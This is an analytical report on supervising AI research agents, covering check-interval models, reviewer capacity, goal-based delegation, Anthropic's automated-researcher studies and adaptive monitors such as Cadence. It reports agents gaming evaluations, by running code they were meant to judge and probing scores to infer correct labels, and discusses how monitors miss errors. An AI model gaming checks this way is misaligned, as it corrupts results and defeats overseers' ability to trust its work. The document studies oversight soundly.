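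In the model, each step has a known probability of being right, and once one step is wrong, every later step is wrong too. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Confirming the work at step j takes time x. If everything is right, the agent continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects each step from i + 1 to m, which takes y per step, and explains the correction, which takes w. The agent then redoes steps m to j, which takes z per step. Step m − 1 is now the last one known to be right, so the calculation for the next check starts from there.

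Let V(i) be the lowest expected time from step i to the end of the task. The expected time with the next check at step j is:

T(i, j) = x + P·V(j) + Σ qₘ[(m − i)y + w + (j − m + 1)z + V(m − 1)]

P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right, qₘ is the probability that the first error is at step m, and the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all choices of j. V is zero after the final check, so a computer can calculate V by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

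Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose probabilities of being right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Suppose the person has verified the first three steps and is deciding whether to check after step 4 or only at the end. The correction time w drops out of this comparison, because someone has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

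Start with V(4), when only step 5 remains. The person has to confirm the result, and there is a 15% chance that they also have to inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it and then check again:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)) = 1.53

Now go back to step 3. If the person checks only at the end, there is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong and a 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% chance that the first error is at step 5:

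T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V(4))

If this is the better choice, V(3) equals T(3, 5), and solving the equation gives 2.39 units. With an extra check after step 4, the expected time is:

T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × V(4) + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(3)) = 2.96

So the extra check isn't worth it. It adds one unit of confirming in the 85% of cases where step 4 is right. It saves one unit of redone work in the 15% where step 4 is wrong, and one unit of inspection in the 12.75% where the first error is at step 5. On average, it adds 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.1275, or about 0.57, units of work.

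The published formula doesn't reproduce the whole example. From step 2, it gives a cost of 3.22 units for checking only at the end and 3.67 for checking next at step 3, yet the paper's schedule includes a check at step 3. The software may count some costs differently. Anyone using the model should recalculate the schedule instead of copying the example.

### How well the step-by-step model works

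Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checkpoints, people finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

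The time saved depended on where the error was. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The average probably overstates the benefit a little, because it appears to come only from trials that contained an error. At the accuracy rates in the model, about a third of these tasks would have no error, and extra checks on those would only add time.

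The study compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end, so it can't show that these checkpoints were better than other intermediate ones. In a simulation in the paper, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random and varied the average number. The best random schedules took only slightly longer than the model's. For tasks whose steps are all alike, choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them exactly.

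Placement matters more when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, four steps each had a 75% chance of being right, the steps around them had 90% or 95%, and the model placed more of its checks among the four. When every step of a 16-step task was 99% reliable, the model left only the final check. The square-root rule gives a similar answer. With the paper's times of 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one, the best interval is about 12 steps, and a 16-step task takes less time overall with one check than with two.

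Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for research:

- Every output is clearly right or wrong, unlike the grading of a refusal in the deception run.
- Someone who confirms a step can treat all earlier steps as correct. A reviewer could confirm that a chart matches the grades without noticing that the grades are wrong.
- Reviewers recognise errors when they check. Even in the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.
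- Time is the only cost. Zhou and colleagues accept that some errors do lasting harm, and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

The model therefore suits the routine parts of a research run, such as preparing 20 similar datasets, better than the decisions that determine what the result means.

### How many actions can go unreviewed

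A team may also want to know what share of an agent's actions it can leave unreviewed. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for this. Let a be the unreviewed share, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the basic harm expected from an unreviewed action. Errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, and β measures how strongly. The expected cost per action is:

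c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is a* = (c − h)/(2βh), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With β = 1.5 and harm equal to 0.3 times the cost of a review, a* is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. (The book describes this harm as a third of the review cost, but exactly a third would give an a* of 0.67.) If the harm is 0.8 times the review cost, a* falls to 0.08. Once the harm is at least as large as the review cost, a* is zero and people should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has estimated these quantities for real agents, so only the general pattern is informative.

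The result for high stakes assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it is a less strict safety rule than it appears. The only loss the formula counts for a reviewed action is the reviewer's time. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of the errors in the actions they review, the errors they miss can do harm and spread just like errors in unreviewed actions. The share of errors that nobody stops is then u = 1 − d(1 − a), and the expected harm per action is hu(1 + βu).

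If people review every action and catch 13.6% of errors, u is 0.864 and the harm is 1.98h per action, compared with 2.5h without review. Complete review therefore removes only about a fifth of the harm, whereas in the original formula it removes all of it. Even if reviewers catch 50% of errors, about a third of the harm remains.

Whether such reviews are worthwhile depends on how far errors spread. If errors don't spread, a review that catches 13.6% of them is worthwhile only when h is more than seven times c. With β = 1.5, h needs to be only about twice c, because each error that a reviewer catches would have led to others.

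For a very harmful action, reviewing every case may be the best option and still leave most of the danger in place. The team then has to find a better check or prevent the agent from taking the action.

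## What supervising too closely costs

The formula for the best check interval uses a single fixed value for the burden of each review, mainly the reviewer's time. Close supervision can also leave agents idle, disrupt work that was going well, and replace an agent's plan with a worse one. A team that ignores these harms will check too often.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Time spent on one agent is not available for another. Olsen and Goodrich worked out the consequences for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). A robot's neglect time is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction effort is, roughly, how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can run at once, called the fan-out, is:

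fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10.

In the deception run, a review takes 20 minutes. With 3.7 hours between reviews, one person can supervise about 12 agents. If errors do ten times as much harm, the interval falls to 1.2 hours and the fan-out to 4.6, so one person can supervise four agents.

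Neglect time is harder to observe in research than in robotics. When a simple robot stops at a tree, anyone can see that it needs help. But Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An agent with a bad grading rule can similarly appear to make progress, so the supervisor has to choose a neglect time from the error rate. In the example, the chance of a new consequential error is about 17% after 3.7 hours and 6% after 1.2 hours.

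People who distrust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time however capable the robot is. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. It finds that the two most common earlier models, which combine these times, overestimate fan-out. A nervous supervisor who checks each agent every hour can handle only four agents, even if each could safely work alone for 3.7 hours.

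### Agents left waiting

A fan-out of 12 also assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time and that the supervisor always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

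They measured the waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. On average, people took 82 seconds to deal with a problem, and aircraft waited 35 seconds while the person dealt with another aircraft and 264 seconds because the person had not noticed the problem. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software people used. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which aircraft armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The differences between versions are uncertain because only three people used each one. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both easy and hard sessions.

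We can estimate the queue for research agents with a standard model. Suppose agents work for 3.7 hours on average between reviews, reviews take 20 minutes on average, and both times vary randomly (following exponential distributions). Each agent stops work until its review is finished, and one reviewer is always on duty.

| Agents | Average wait before a review | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Agents working at any moment |
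| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 minutes | 32% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 19 minutes | 61% | 6.8 |
| 12 | 45 minutes | 84% | 9.3 |
| 16 | 92 minutes | 96% | 10.6 |

With 12 agents, the average wait is more than twice as long as the review. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, adding a tenth agent pushes a reviewer past 70%.

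*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a result that seems to conflict with this, that the largest team of robots a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out. The table suggests how both results could be right. Going from 12 agents to 16 still gets more work done, but it adds only 1.3 working agents because all the agents wait longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an idle agent costs. An agent that is holding no computers costs almost nothing, but one that has reserved a cluster of graphics processors may cost more per hour than the reviewer.

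The model is also optimistic about nights, when a one-minute decision can hold up a run until morning.

### A thousand agents without a reviewer

If each person reviewed 12 agents, a team of 1,000 agents would need about 83 people reviewing around the clock. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of that size at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with nobody directing it.

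Before the run, people gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. They also made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, then left the agents to work out the rest.

Software checked the agents during the run. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. A grader checked each submitted proof using Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

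Anthropic's first version of the proof, in September, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The November team used a third as many tokens (the units of text a model writes) and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison doesn't show that the researcher slowed the agents down, because the November team also had a newer model, many more agents and lemmas from the first attempt. Early attempts in September failed when agents lost track of what others had done, and a better system for sharing work solved the problem. Better records may therefore remove some of the apparent need for supervision.

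The project does show that one person's attention need not limit how many agents can run when software can check the results. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted to prove. No comparable software could have checked the deception run, where the open question was what to count as honest.

### Prompts that disrupt the work

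Frequent reviews can also make the work worse. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had people supervise a mixed fleet of simulated vehicles. A program assigned tasks to the vehicles and prompted the person, at one of three rates, to consider a new plan. The person could accept, reject or edit the plan, or ask for another at any time. Rapid replanning raised people's workload, and the fleet performed worse.

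The rate of prompting was part of the problem, but Cummings and colleagues found that people who ignored the prompts and made rapid changes of their own also increased their workload and reduced the fleet's performance. People who cooperated with the planner did better, but they also tended to have more video game experience, so skill may explain some of the difference. Cooperation would help less if the planner's proposals were bad.

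A follow-up study let people choose how often the program prompted them (Maere and Clare, 2010, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*). Most people changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they had started with. With more replanning, the fleet destroyed more targets but tracked them less well, so the best rate depended on which task mattered more.

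Tools that encourage people to make small improvements can cause the same trouble. One version of the software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. The three people who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft.

A research project differs from a fleet of vehicles, but frequent changes can disrupt it too. If a supervisor rewrites the 800 test questions after the agent has used them to measure deception before training, the agent has to repeat the measurement. A review that changes nothing only takes time, though reviewers also catch less when they face many review requests. Supervisors can reduce the disruption by saving minor suggestions for the end of a stage and interrupting only for errors that later work would build on.

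### Delegating by goals and constraints

As an alternative to frequent prompts, the human-factors researchers Miller and Parasuraman proposed instructing automation much as a manager instructs a capable employee. The supervisor states a goal and any limits on how to reach it, adds as much of a plan as the situation needs, and leaves the rest to the machine.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes an early system of this kind, called Playbook. It grouped common tasks for unmanned vehicles into "plays", as in sports, and the operator chose one from a set of templates. Clare thought ready-made plays might be too limiting in complex, changing situations, and tested a more flexible version in which people could change the planner's goals during a mission.

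In a study of thirty people, some used a planner with fixed goals, some could choose one goal at a time, and some could choose several. Those who could choose several rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also changed the goals less often and had a better grasp of the situation. Overall, though, neither the system's performance nor people's workload differed significantly between fixed and adjustable goals, so the benefits are less certain than they appear from the ratings.

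The planner with one goal at a time was especially good at finding new targets, but some people who used it broke the mission's rules, for example by destroying a target without permission. Research carries the same risk, since an agent told only to halve a model's measured rate of deception could do so by training the model to refuse questions.

For the deception run, the instructions might be: "Find out whether this method makes the model less deceptive when it answers. Report refusals separately. Keep every answer. Don't stop any job you didn't start." The agent can then decide how to write the code, schedule the training and recover from crashes. The supervisor has to foresee refusals to write the second instruction. A more general one, such as "an improvement doesn't count if the model simply says less", would also cover vague or evasive answers that nobody had thought of. But general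 instructions are easier to misinterpret, so someone still has to read a sample of the graded answers.

### Human instructions and the agent's own plan

Delegation helps only if people choose the right things to specify. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 suggest that human instructions about method add little on some problems.

In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

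While developing the system, Wen and colleagues tried giving the agents a fixed procedure: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did worse than when they organised the work themselves. The procedure pushed them into full training before testing the assumption behind an idea, whereas agents left alone ran a small experiment first. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) says that too much structure "hurt their progress badly". But Wen and colleagues base this finding on development logs, give no figures for it and did not validate it at full scale.

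The team made faster progress and reached a higher score when each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example carries. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. A list of specific ideas worked much worse than the vague directions. Claude wrote that list, so the result is evidence against detailed instructions in general but little evidence about instructions written by humans.

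The second study, published in August, tested human ideas directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, the agents tried to train a small model to score better on several public benchmarks without losing other abilities. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

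For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from their results and try again, while the researchers could not, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on that problem, compared with 20% for people, but that second figure is the average of the human proposals.

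Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal and 30 in which they chose their own direction. In a further test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), Chen and colleagues compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but by less than the uncertainty in the results. Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

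This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that different starting points helped. The August test is stronger evidence, because it repeated each condition seven times, while the earlier test compared one team that was given directions with one that wasn't. The two tests also used different problems, so different starting points may help on some problems and not others.

Neither result shows that human ideas were harmful. The agents had to try the human proposal first but could abandon it after a fair attempt, so a poor proposal did little harm. Both groups also read the same published research, most of it presumably by people. The direct evidence that human instructions can be worse than an agent's own plan comes from the fixed procedure in the first study. AutoResearchClaw may provide more, since runs with human approval at every stage scored lower than runs with a few chosen checkpoints,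 though luck could explain the difference.

It is expensive for a researcher to spend a day on an idea that adds nothing. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Eight hours of a researcher's time therefore cost $1,200, more than the fees of about $960 for five agents working for 48 hours.

### Why benchmarks limit the lesson

When every attempt produces a score, agents can recover from a bad starting idea. They try something else after a few low scores, and the starting idea stops mattering. If nothing measures success, an agent can pursue a bad idea to the end, so advice at the start may help much more. Chen and colleagues' caution about hard-to-supervise research applies here. They have since changed "Reliably Mitigate" in their paper's title to "Mitigate Well-characterized".

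People had also already made many of the important judgements in the August study. They chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Those choices mattered because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that did not work more widely.

The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods all passed, even though they lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test in all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A supervisor might reasonably refuse to give up that much usefulness for a safer model, but the agents had no reason to raise the question.

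### The case for steering

Some safety researchers think people give up too much control when they let an agent choose the method and then review the result. They distinguish research with a known goal, such as a higher benchmark score, from research that explores a direction without knowing where it leads. In exploratory work, a finished report may not show which paths the agent ignored or why it abandoned a promising one. By then, revisiting those decisions could mean repeating weeks of work. These researchers also worry that companies that see human review as a bottleneck will eventually remove it.

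The Anthropic studies didn't test this argument, so they don't refute it. People set up the problems and examined the results, but nobody guided the agents from one experiment to the next. The 1,000-agent project ran without a researcher's guidance, but its goal was set before it began.

The weak-to-strong study gives some support for steering. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no measurable difference. Someone following the project might have told the agents earlier to test their ideas on more varied data. But Wen and colleagues suspect the fault was in their own attempt to transfer the method, in which case steering might not have helped.

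The agents' cheating is evidence both for and against close supervision. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge, and some worked out the correct labels by submitting slightly different answers and comparing the scores. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so better instructions at the start would probably not have prevented them. Reviewers found the cheating and disqualified the results, which shows that checking afterwards can work when the rules are clear. But when the researchers blocked known tricks, the agents found new ones.

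The experiments with vehicles are evidence against constant intervention, which is a stronger policy than steering. Their most striking finding is a reason to pay more attention to each agent, since most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. Advocates of steering sometimes argue that nobody would hire a researcher and then ignore them for months. They are probably right, but a good manager also wouldn't insist on approving every command the researcher ran.

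A supervisor can steer without checking more often. At each planned review, the agent could list the directions it considered but dropped, and why, and the supervisor could reopen one or change the goal. If this added ten minutes to each 20-minute review, one person could supervise about eight agents instead of 12, before allowing for queues. The extra time is probably well spent on an exploratory project, where a wrong turn might otherwise go unnoticed for days, but it is harder to justify when the wrong turn would show up on a trustworthy benchmark within hours.

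## Tightening and loosening supervision during a run

A supervision schedule fixed before a run can't adjust to what happens during it. By the sixth hour of the deception run, one agent may have followed its plan without trouble, while another has crashed twice, shrunk the training job and rewritten its grader. It seems sensible to watch the second agent more closely. How well this works depends on whether signs of trouble accompany the errors that matter, and there were no such signs with the bad grading rule.

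### What can trigger a change, and who decides

Researchers who study adaptive automation have tried several kinds of trigger for reassigning tasks between people and machines. In a cockpit, the trigger usually determines whether the pilot or the computer does a task. With a research agent, it can also determine when the next review takes place.

| Trigger | Example in the deception run | Main weakness |
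| --- | --- | --- |
| An event | A crash or a surprisingly good result brings the next review forward | Many errors cause no event |
| The reviewer's performance | A colleague takes over some reviews after the reviewer misses an error | Somebody has to find out what the reviewer missed |
| The reviewer's state | Software suggests a break after a string of two-second approvals | Haste or tiredness may not mean that the reviewer missed anything |
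| A model of the task | The team adds a check where it expects trouble, such as when the trained model's answers arrive | The team may expect trouble in the wrong place |
| The clock | The reviewer grades some answers by hand every four hours | The timing ignores how the run is going |

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Cadence* how much event triggers can miss. They tested LivePlan, a monitor that watches a coding agent for set patterns, such as repeating the same action, and gives advice when it detects one. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and in 35 of those failures the monitor detected none of its set patterns. In these cases the agent had changed the wrong part of the program, or repaired the right part badly or incompletely.

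There is less evidence on triggers based on the reviewer's state. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, note that little research has examined whether changes in a person's workload, fatigue or trust predict how well they take over when automation fails. Such triggers are usually meant to keep people moderately busy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that too little work can be as harmful as too much.

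*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance and the handling of failures by about a third of a standard deviation each. Triggers based on the person's state seemed to work best and those based on performance worst, partly because people can resent a machine that takes over when they make mistakes. This ranking deserves little weight because Johnson gives no separate figures for each trigger and cites at least one of the main studies under the wrong title and journal.

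Either the person or the software can have the authority to change the level. People are not very good at judging when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that they tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. But software can change the level at a bad moment. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a compromise, used to control a robotic arm, where the software changed the level by default and the operator could override it, which improved performance.

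It makes sense to make supervision of a research agent easier to tighten than to loosen. The software, the agent and the supervisor could all call for an extra review, but only the supervisor could cancel one, because an unnecessary review wastes 20 minutes while missing a necessary one can ruin the whole run.

### Ten minutes of manual work

In flight simulations in the early 1990s, people were bad at noticing the failures of a computer whose reliability never changed. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether temporarily giving people the computer's task would help. Participants steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while a computer handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people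 whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the computer handled the gauges throughout.

All the groups detected few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten manual minutes, both groups that had taken over the gauges detected significantly more. The first group's result is more convincing because the second group was selected for poor scores, and people who score poorly tend to do better next time anyway. Only 40 minutes of automation followed the manual period, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a day of supervising agents. It also can't show whether people improved because they had practised with the gauges or because the handover reminded them that the gauges mattered.

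Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied how much of a control task to automate and when to automate it. According to Johnson, the level of automation had the larger effect on how much work got done, while switching automation on for periods improved people's performance on a second monitoring task. Participants also understood the situation better when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions.

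People watched the gauges better after handling them manually, but they watched a second task better when a computer handled the first. Together, the two experiments suggest that manual work on one task takes attention away from others. A supervisor who spends an hour on one agent's analysis will probably know that analysis well and notice less about the other 11 agents.

Ten minutes in every 90 would add up to 80 minutes over a 12-hour run, as much time as four reviews. The supervisor could use that time to rerun one analysis from the raw answers, or to grade 50 of the trained model's answers before seeing the agent's grades. About 12 of the 50 would be refusals, so the supervisor would have to decide how to count them. Grading by hand would therefore check the agent's work as well as give the supervisor practice, so it is worth doing even if the 1996 result doesn't apply to research.

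### A check interval that grows and resets

Wang and colleagues built Cadence, a system that supervises coding agents as they fix bugs and adjusts how often it checks them based on how the run is going. The reviewer is a language model rather than a person.

Wang and colleagues first tested checks at fixed intervals. An agent based on GPT-5-mini tried 300 bug reports from open-source projects alone and solved 145. It then repeated them while a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked its work and gave it advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 37 (23.87%) with checks every 3 steps, but only 22 (14.19%) with checks every 15. It solved at least 88.28% of the other 145 tasks again at every interval.

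Frequent checks therefore helped the runs that were in trouble and mostly just used more computing on the others. Some of the 22 tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without any advice, so the test says more about the difference between intervals than about the value of sparse checks. And a supervisor doesn't know at the start which kind of run they have. Cadence tries to find out along the way:

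1. The first check comes when the agent proposes its fifth step. The monitor reads the task, its own recent advice, the latest steps and the action that the agent is about to take.
2. If the work is on track or only slightly off, the monitor gives a mild verdict. The action goes ahead, the agent receives some advice, and the interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20.
3. If the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the verdict is severe. The monitor discards the action, the agent has to propose another, and the interval returns to five steps.

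If every verdict is mild, the checks come at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. A severe verdict at step 21 would move the next check from step 32 to step 26.

In the main test, GPT-5.2 monitored agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With mini-swe-agent, a simple agent program, Cadence raised the success rate from 17.0% to 42.3%, compared with 34.0% for the best fixed schedule. With Moatless, a program that gives the model ready-made tools, Cadence raised it from 24.0% to 39.7%. LivePlan reached 35.3% with Moatless, close enough that Cadence's lead could be due to chance.

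The flexible schedule explains less of this success than it seems to, because Cadence could also discard a bad step, while the fixed-schedule monitor could only give advice. When Wang and colleagues let the fixed schedules discard steps too, the success rate with a check every five steps was 42.0% of tasks. The table lists all the schedules that could discard steps, from fewest checks to most.

| Schedule | Checks per task | Tasks solved |
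| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible, starts at 5 steps and grows by 6 | 4.4 | 34.0% |
| Flexible, starts at 7 and grows by 2 | 4.6 | 36.0% |
| Fixed, every 7 steps | 5.1 | 33.3% |
| Flexible, starts at 5 and grows by 4 | 5.5 | 37.0% |
| Flexible, starts at 5 and grows by 2 (standard) | 5.9 | 42.3% |
| Fixed, every 5 steps | 8.0 | 42.0% |
| Flexible, starts at 3 and grows by 2 | 9.1 | 41.0% |
| Fixed, every 3 steps | 12.5 | 45.7% |

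The standard version did as well as checking every five steps, while using about a quarter fewer checks. The flexible schedules did better than the fixed one at around five checks per task, but had no advantage at eight or nine. Flexibility therefore seems to help most when reviews are scarce, as they are when people do them. Luck may also have slightly improved the standard version's result, since it solved five percentage points more tasks than a setting with nearly as many checks.

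The timing of checks also explains few of the failures. Wang and colleagues attributed 8% of 284 failed tasks to a check that came too late. In 50%, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in 39% the agent accepted good advice but didn't fully carry it out.

These results don't transfer directly to human supervisors. The monitor was always available, never got tired, and was probably much better at the task than the agent. It also helped stronger agents less. The gain was 25 points for an agent that solved 17% of tasks alone, 15 points for one that solved 38%, and 5 points for one that solved 48%. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the strongest agent's runs were shorter and left fewer chances to intervene. But a person supervising a very capable agent may have little to offer on the technical work, and should probably concentrate on what the team wants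 from it.

### How much a clean review should count

Cadence's interval grows from 5 steps to 11 after three mild verdicts. That growth may be much too fast with a human reviewer, because a review can find no errors when the reviewer has missed one.

Suppose again that half of a team's projects are hard, with 0.2 consequential errors per hour, and half are easy, with 0.02, so the average rate is 0.11 at the start. Someone reviews a run every four hours and has found nothing after 12 hours. The square-root rule gives a longer best interval between reviews as the error rate falls, but how far the team should lower its estimate of that rate depends on the reviewer.

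| Catch rate | Chance that the project is hard | Estimated errors per hour | How much longer the interval should be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 0.039 | 69% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.066 | 29% |
| 13.6% | 43% | 0.097 | 7% |

With the weakest reviewer, 12 clean hours justify almost no loosening. But if the first review finds a genuine error, the chance that the project is hard rises from 50% to about 90% at all three catch rates. This is a good reason to loosen supervision slowly and tighten it quickly, as Cadence does, and to loosen it even more slowly when the reviews are shallow.

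### Errors that come in clusters

The example assumes that a project's error rate stays the same and the supervisor learns what it is. The rate might also rise after each error. Yan and colleagues looked for signs of this in records of real agents. They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent has a false picture of the project, from action incidents, in which it attempts something that its tools or the situation don't allow. One coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the file that contained it.

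Yan and colleagues describe the rate of incidents with a self-exciting model, known as a Hawkes process. For a single type of incident, a simple version is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−β(t − s))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all past incidents, each at its own time s. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at speed β. With two types of incident, each type can also raise the rate of the other.

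Suppose μ is 0.05 per hour, α is 0.2 and β is 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The rate jumps to 0.25 just after a first incident, then falls to 0.12 after two hours and 0.06 after six. The chance of another incident within two hours is about 30%, compared with 10% if nothing had happened. Each incident directly causes α/β = 0.4 more on average. Those cause others in turn, so each background incident leads to about 1.7 incidents in total, including itself.

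The evidence from real logs comes from two collections. In the first, Yan and colleagues labelled incidents in 163 coding sessions and fitted models with and without a memory of past incidents. They tested both on 78 sessions they had set aside, which contained 52 incidents. The model with memory predicted the timing of incidents better, with a likelihood about 20% higher per incident, a useful but modest gain. Memory also improved predictions in the second collection, which had 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals.

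Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. Their labels are provisional, and they had explored other versions of the model before settling on the larger of their two test sets. The clustering also doesn't prove that one incident causes the next. Incidents would cluster in the same way if some sessions were harder than others, and the comparison model had no direct measure of difficulty.

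An incident is a reason to tighten supervision whether it makes further incidents more likely or is only a sign that the project is hard, but when to loosen supervision again depends on which is true. If incidents cause more incidents, the danger fades after a few quiet hours, or sooner if someone removes the mistake from the agent's files and context. A few quiet hours change little if the project is hard, so a supervisor who can't tell which is true should probably wait for several clean reviews.

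### A learned policy for handing over control

In the second half of the paper, Yan and colleagues use only simulation to study when a person should take control from an agent and when to give it back. The simulated project has two modes. In one, a person directs the work and chooses how hard to check the AI's contributions. In the other, the AI works alone with a small automatic safeguard. The score rises with progress and final quality, and falls with operating costs, instability and each handover.

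A program learned by trial and error how closely to check and how urgently to hand over control. For each type of incident, it kept 20 running tallies, which rose by one with every incident of that type and faded at different speeds. In an example run, the program became more inclined to call in the person after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more inclined to give control back.

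When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout. A version without the tallies scored −95.0 when the AI started and −97.2 when the person started, which was worse than never handing over from the person.

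It's not surprising that remembering incidents helped, because each incident in the simulator raised the rate of later ones. The same incident tallies didn't improve two other learning methods. The best policy also depended heavily on quantities that nobody has measured for real agents. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time at the standard settings. That share fell to 1% when incidents triggered each other half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they triggered each other 1.5 times as strongly.

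The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens. In the deception run, nobody would have recorded the bad grading rule as an incident, so a supervisor following the policy would have left the agent alone.

### Learning from what people approve

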